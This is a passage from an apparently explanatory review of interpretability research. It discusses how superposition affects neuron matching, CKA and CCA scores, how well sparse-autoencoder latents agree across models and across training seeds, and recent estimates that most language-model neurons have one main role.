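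They then trained an autoencoder with 64 latents on each network. Comparing latents instead of neurons sharply raised the soft matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons, to nearly 1 for the largest pair. The score fell for the networks with 8 neurons, perhaps because those two networks had fewer features in common. In this artificial setting, a correspondence can be hidden because the networks mix features into neurons differently, and an autoencoder can largely recover it.

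For trained image classifiers, nobody knows the true features. Longon and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet50 and two copies of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on 50,000 ImageNet images. In ResNet50, using autoencoder latents instead of neurons lowered the score at a middle layer and raised it at a late one. In the transformer, the score rose at both depths, more so at the later one. The researchers suggest that later layers represent rarer and more complex features, which favour superposition. At the middle layer of ResNet50, each neuron may already have represented mostly one feature, so the autoencoder's errors lowered the score more than separating features raised it.

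The score could rise even without superposition. If two layers contained the same features along axes rotated relative to each other, their neurons would match badly, but autoencoders could still recover the same latents from both. This is a particular concern for the transformer, because the researchers measured what its MLP blocks add to the residual stream, whose axes are not privileged, rather than the blocks' hidden neurons. The late-layer result for ResNet50 is better evidence, since the measured values pass directly into a ReLU. Longon and colleagues also acknowledge that an autoencoder might construct new representations instead of separating existing ones.

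Separating features can lower measured similarity when linear regression replaces one-to-one matching. One network's latents generally predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. Longon and colleagues attribute this to the combined errors of two imperfect autoencoders. One-to-one scores for neurons may start so low that even a flawed separation improves them.

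### Effects on CKA and CCA

Whole-layer measures do not escape the problem. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out how much superposition lowers linear CKA. Suppose that both networks have the same n uncorrelated features with equal variance, and that matrices A_a and A_b mix them into the two networks' neurons. Define G = AᵀA for each network, which records how much each pair of features overlaps in the neurons. With enough inputs,

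$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i,j} (G_a)_{ij}\,(G_b)_{ij}}{\lVert G_a \rVert_F\,\lVert G_b \rVert_F}$$

where i and j run over the features. The score depends on how each network mixes the features, even though the features themselves are identical. If each network has m neurons and mixes the features at random, independently of the other, CKA is roughly m/(m + n).

The table applies this to three invented pairs of networks, each with 1,000 features. The last column extends the calculation to the canonical correlations that PWCCA averages.

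| Neurons in each network | Features in common | Expected CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The pair in the last row shares only half its features but scores higher than the pair in the first row, which shares all of them. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. They also suggest that larger models may look more alike partly because they compress their features less.

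A low score doesn't necessarily mean that either network has lost information. If each input contains at most k of n possible features, the number of neurons needed to recover them exactly grows roughly as k ln(n/k). With 1,000 features and at most 10 per input, this is about 46, up to a constant factor, so 100 neurons might be enough. In simulations, autoencoders trained only on the neurons' activations recovered most of the hidden agreement when there were enough neurons to make recovery possible.

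Random, independent mixing is an extreme assumption. The rotation tests showed that trained networks' neuron axes agree better than random axes do, so real scores should fall less than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues point out that some prominent features may reliably get their own neurons.

Their test on pretrained models used DINO and CLIP, two families of image encoders. In most comparisons, one model's latents were better than its raw activations at predicting the other model's activations. However, the researchers had trained the two autoencoders jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. This training would probably have given the latents an advantage even if superposition had played no role.

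### Matching features across language models

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) looked for shared features in language models of different sizes and versions. They compared pairs such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoders had between 16,384 and 65,536 latents and were trained on residual stream activations, so the study compares features without using MLP neurons.

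Lan and colleagues paired each latent in one model with its most correlated latent in the other. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest activations had no keyword in common. For the main results, they also removed pairs that shared a partner.

Next they tested whether the remaining features were arranged similarly in the two models. For each model, they built a matrix whose rows were the decoder weights of the matched features, then compared the matrices using SVCCA and representational similarity analysis. In the studies described earlier, each row was an input. Here, a high score means that features close together in one model tend to be close together in the other. Previous work had found one such shared arrangement, with features for the months forming a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

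Similarity was high between the middle layers of several pairs of models. As a baseline, Lan and colleagues paired the same features at random, which keeps each model's features but destroys the matching. This control works well for detecting a shared arrangement, but it does not estimate what share of features two models have in common, because the filters had already removed many of the poor matches. They report that leaving in the pairs for punctuation and similar tokens greatly lowered the scores.

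### Autoencoders that differ by seed

All these tests use latents as a stand-in for a network's features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the latents stay the same when autoencoders are retrained on the same network. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights.

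The researchers matched the latents one to one with the Hungarian algorithm. They compared weights instead of activations, which is possible because both autoencoders take the same neurons as input. For each pair of latents, they computed the *cosine similarity* of the encoder weights and, separately, of the decoder weights. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They counted a latent as shared if both comparisons matched it to the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

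Only 42% of the latents were shared. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Comparing more training runs matched more latents, but only gradually. When Paulo and Belrose compared each Pythia autoencoder with eight others, about 35% of its latents still appeared in none of them.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A written description of this latent scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of distinguishing text that activated it from text that did not. The latent's assigned partner responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only about 0.10. Latents found in more of the autoencoders were easier to describe on average, but a single training run evidently misses some features that people can understand.

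The result also depends on the settings. More latents or a higher k lowered the share in common, while longer training raised it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty had a larger share of latents in common than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders had found more than 90% in common on GPT-2. The cat, car and tree example shows why k can matter. With k = 2, an autoencoder could rebuild every activation in network A using one latent for p and another for q. A tree would activate both, and no latent would represent trees alone. Matching latents between A and B would then be no better than matching neurons.

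This makes failed matches hard to interpret. If two autoencoders trained on one network share only 42% of their latents, two networks with identical features might also share only about 42%. A fair test would compare the agreement between networks with the agreement between autoencoders trained separately on one network. Longon and colleagues used randomly initialised autoencoders as a control, which accounts for the greater width and sparsity of the latents but not for the variation between autoencoders trained on the same network. The 42% is not an exact ceiling for their scores, though, because latents with different weights can still have correlated activations.

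Sparse autoencoder latents from two models could match because both models received the same data, regardless of what the models learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks. Text and images already contain recurring patterns, and an untrained network may preserve enough of them for an autoencoder to find. Training autoencoders on untrained copies of both models would show how many matches arise this way.

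### Evidence that most neurons have one main role

Autoencoders would be less necessary if neurons were not mixtures. The boldest estimate comes from Cammarata's October 2026 essay, which reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata examined each neuron's positive and negative activations, called its *poles*, separately because a gated neuron can output both. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

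These percentages depend on judgement. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting weak activations, or treating voyages and steam engines as separate concepts, makes it look less specific. Looking only at strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. The essay presents itself as a working hypothesis and the figures as a rough guide.

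Tigges and colleagues tested related claims in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a *mixture-of-experts* model. It sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons could be used to distinguish passages that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that strong activations are important and describable, although Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

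The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also noted that the 92.2% figure leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. These tests measure how many neurons a model needs, not how many functions each neuron has, and the group has not yet tested the 90% estimate.

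In a November 2026 Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the model instead of what activates them. An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these outputs and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time. This figure excludes neurons that add one concept when their activation is positive and another when it is negative, and neurons that add a single concept in response to unrelated inputs.

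They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make neurons at different depths of one model easier to compare. Two separately trained models do not share coordinates for their residual streams, because rotating a model's residual stream can leave the model's function unchanged. Comparing outputs across models therefore requires a common reference, such as the vocabulary words each neuron makes more likely.

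### Why a clean neuron may have no partner

None of these results comes from matching neurons between separately trained models. Whether a neuron has one role and whether it has a counterpart in another model are separate questions. In the toy case, p and s match perfectly although neither is clean. In the earlier example of one neuron for all cars and four for specific kinds, all five neurons are clean, but the general one correlates at only 0.48 with each of the others. Cammarata's larger image models divided concepts more finely, so this kind of mismatch is likely between models of different sizes.

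Counting poles separately can also make neurons seem not to mix features, even though they remain hard to match. Suppose a neuron in one model represents cats with positive activations and cars with negative ones, while another model uses a separate neuron for each. If the two features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the first neuron correlates at 0.71 with the cat neuron and −0.71 with the car neuron. Splitting its activations by sign before matching would let each half match one of those neurons almost perfectly, provided that cats and cars rarely appear together.

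Background activity can also lower a correlation, as in the earlier example of two neurons that detect the same rare feature but correlate at only 0.30. Someone who looked only at strong activations would describe both neurons the same way.

The 2026 findings weaken the argument that neurons fail to match mainly because networks pack unrelated features together. If GPT-2's neurons are as clean as Cammarata estimates Qwen3-32B's to be, arbitrary packing cannot account for the roughly 95% or more that fall short of the threshold for universality. Most would have to fail for other reasons, such as finer or coarser concepts, background activity or the strictness of the threshold. But GPT-2 is a much older and smaller model, so the estimate may not apply to it. The findings also cast doubt on Dravid and colleagues' explanation for the shrinking fraction of Rosetta Neurons, which assumes that unmatched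 neurons remain mixtures.

A neuron's counterpart is easy to identify when one model is fine-tuned from another, because the fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights. Separately trained models lack this advantage. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned language models with the same neuron in the original model and found that fine-tuning reuses functions from the original training.
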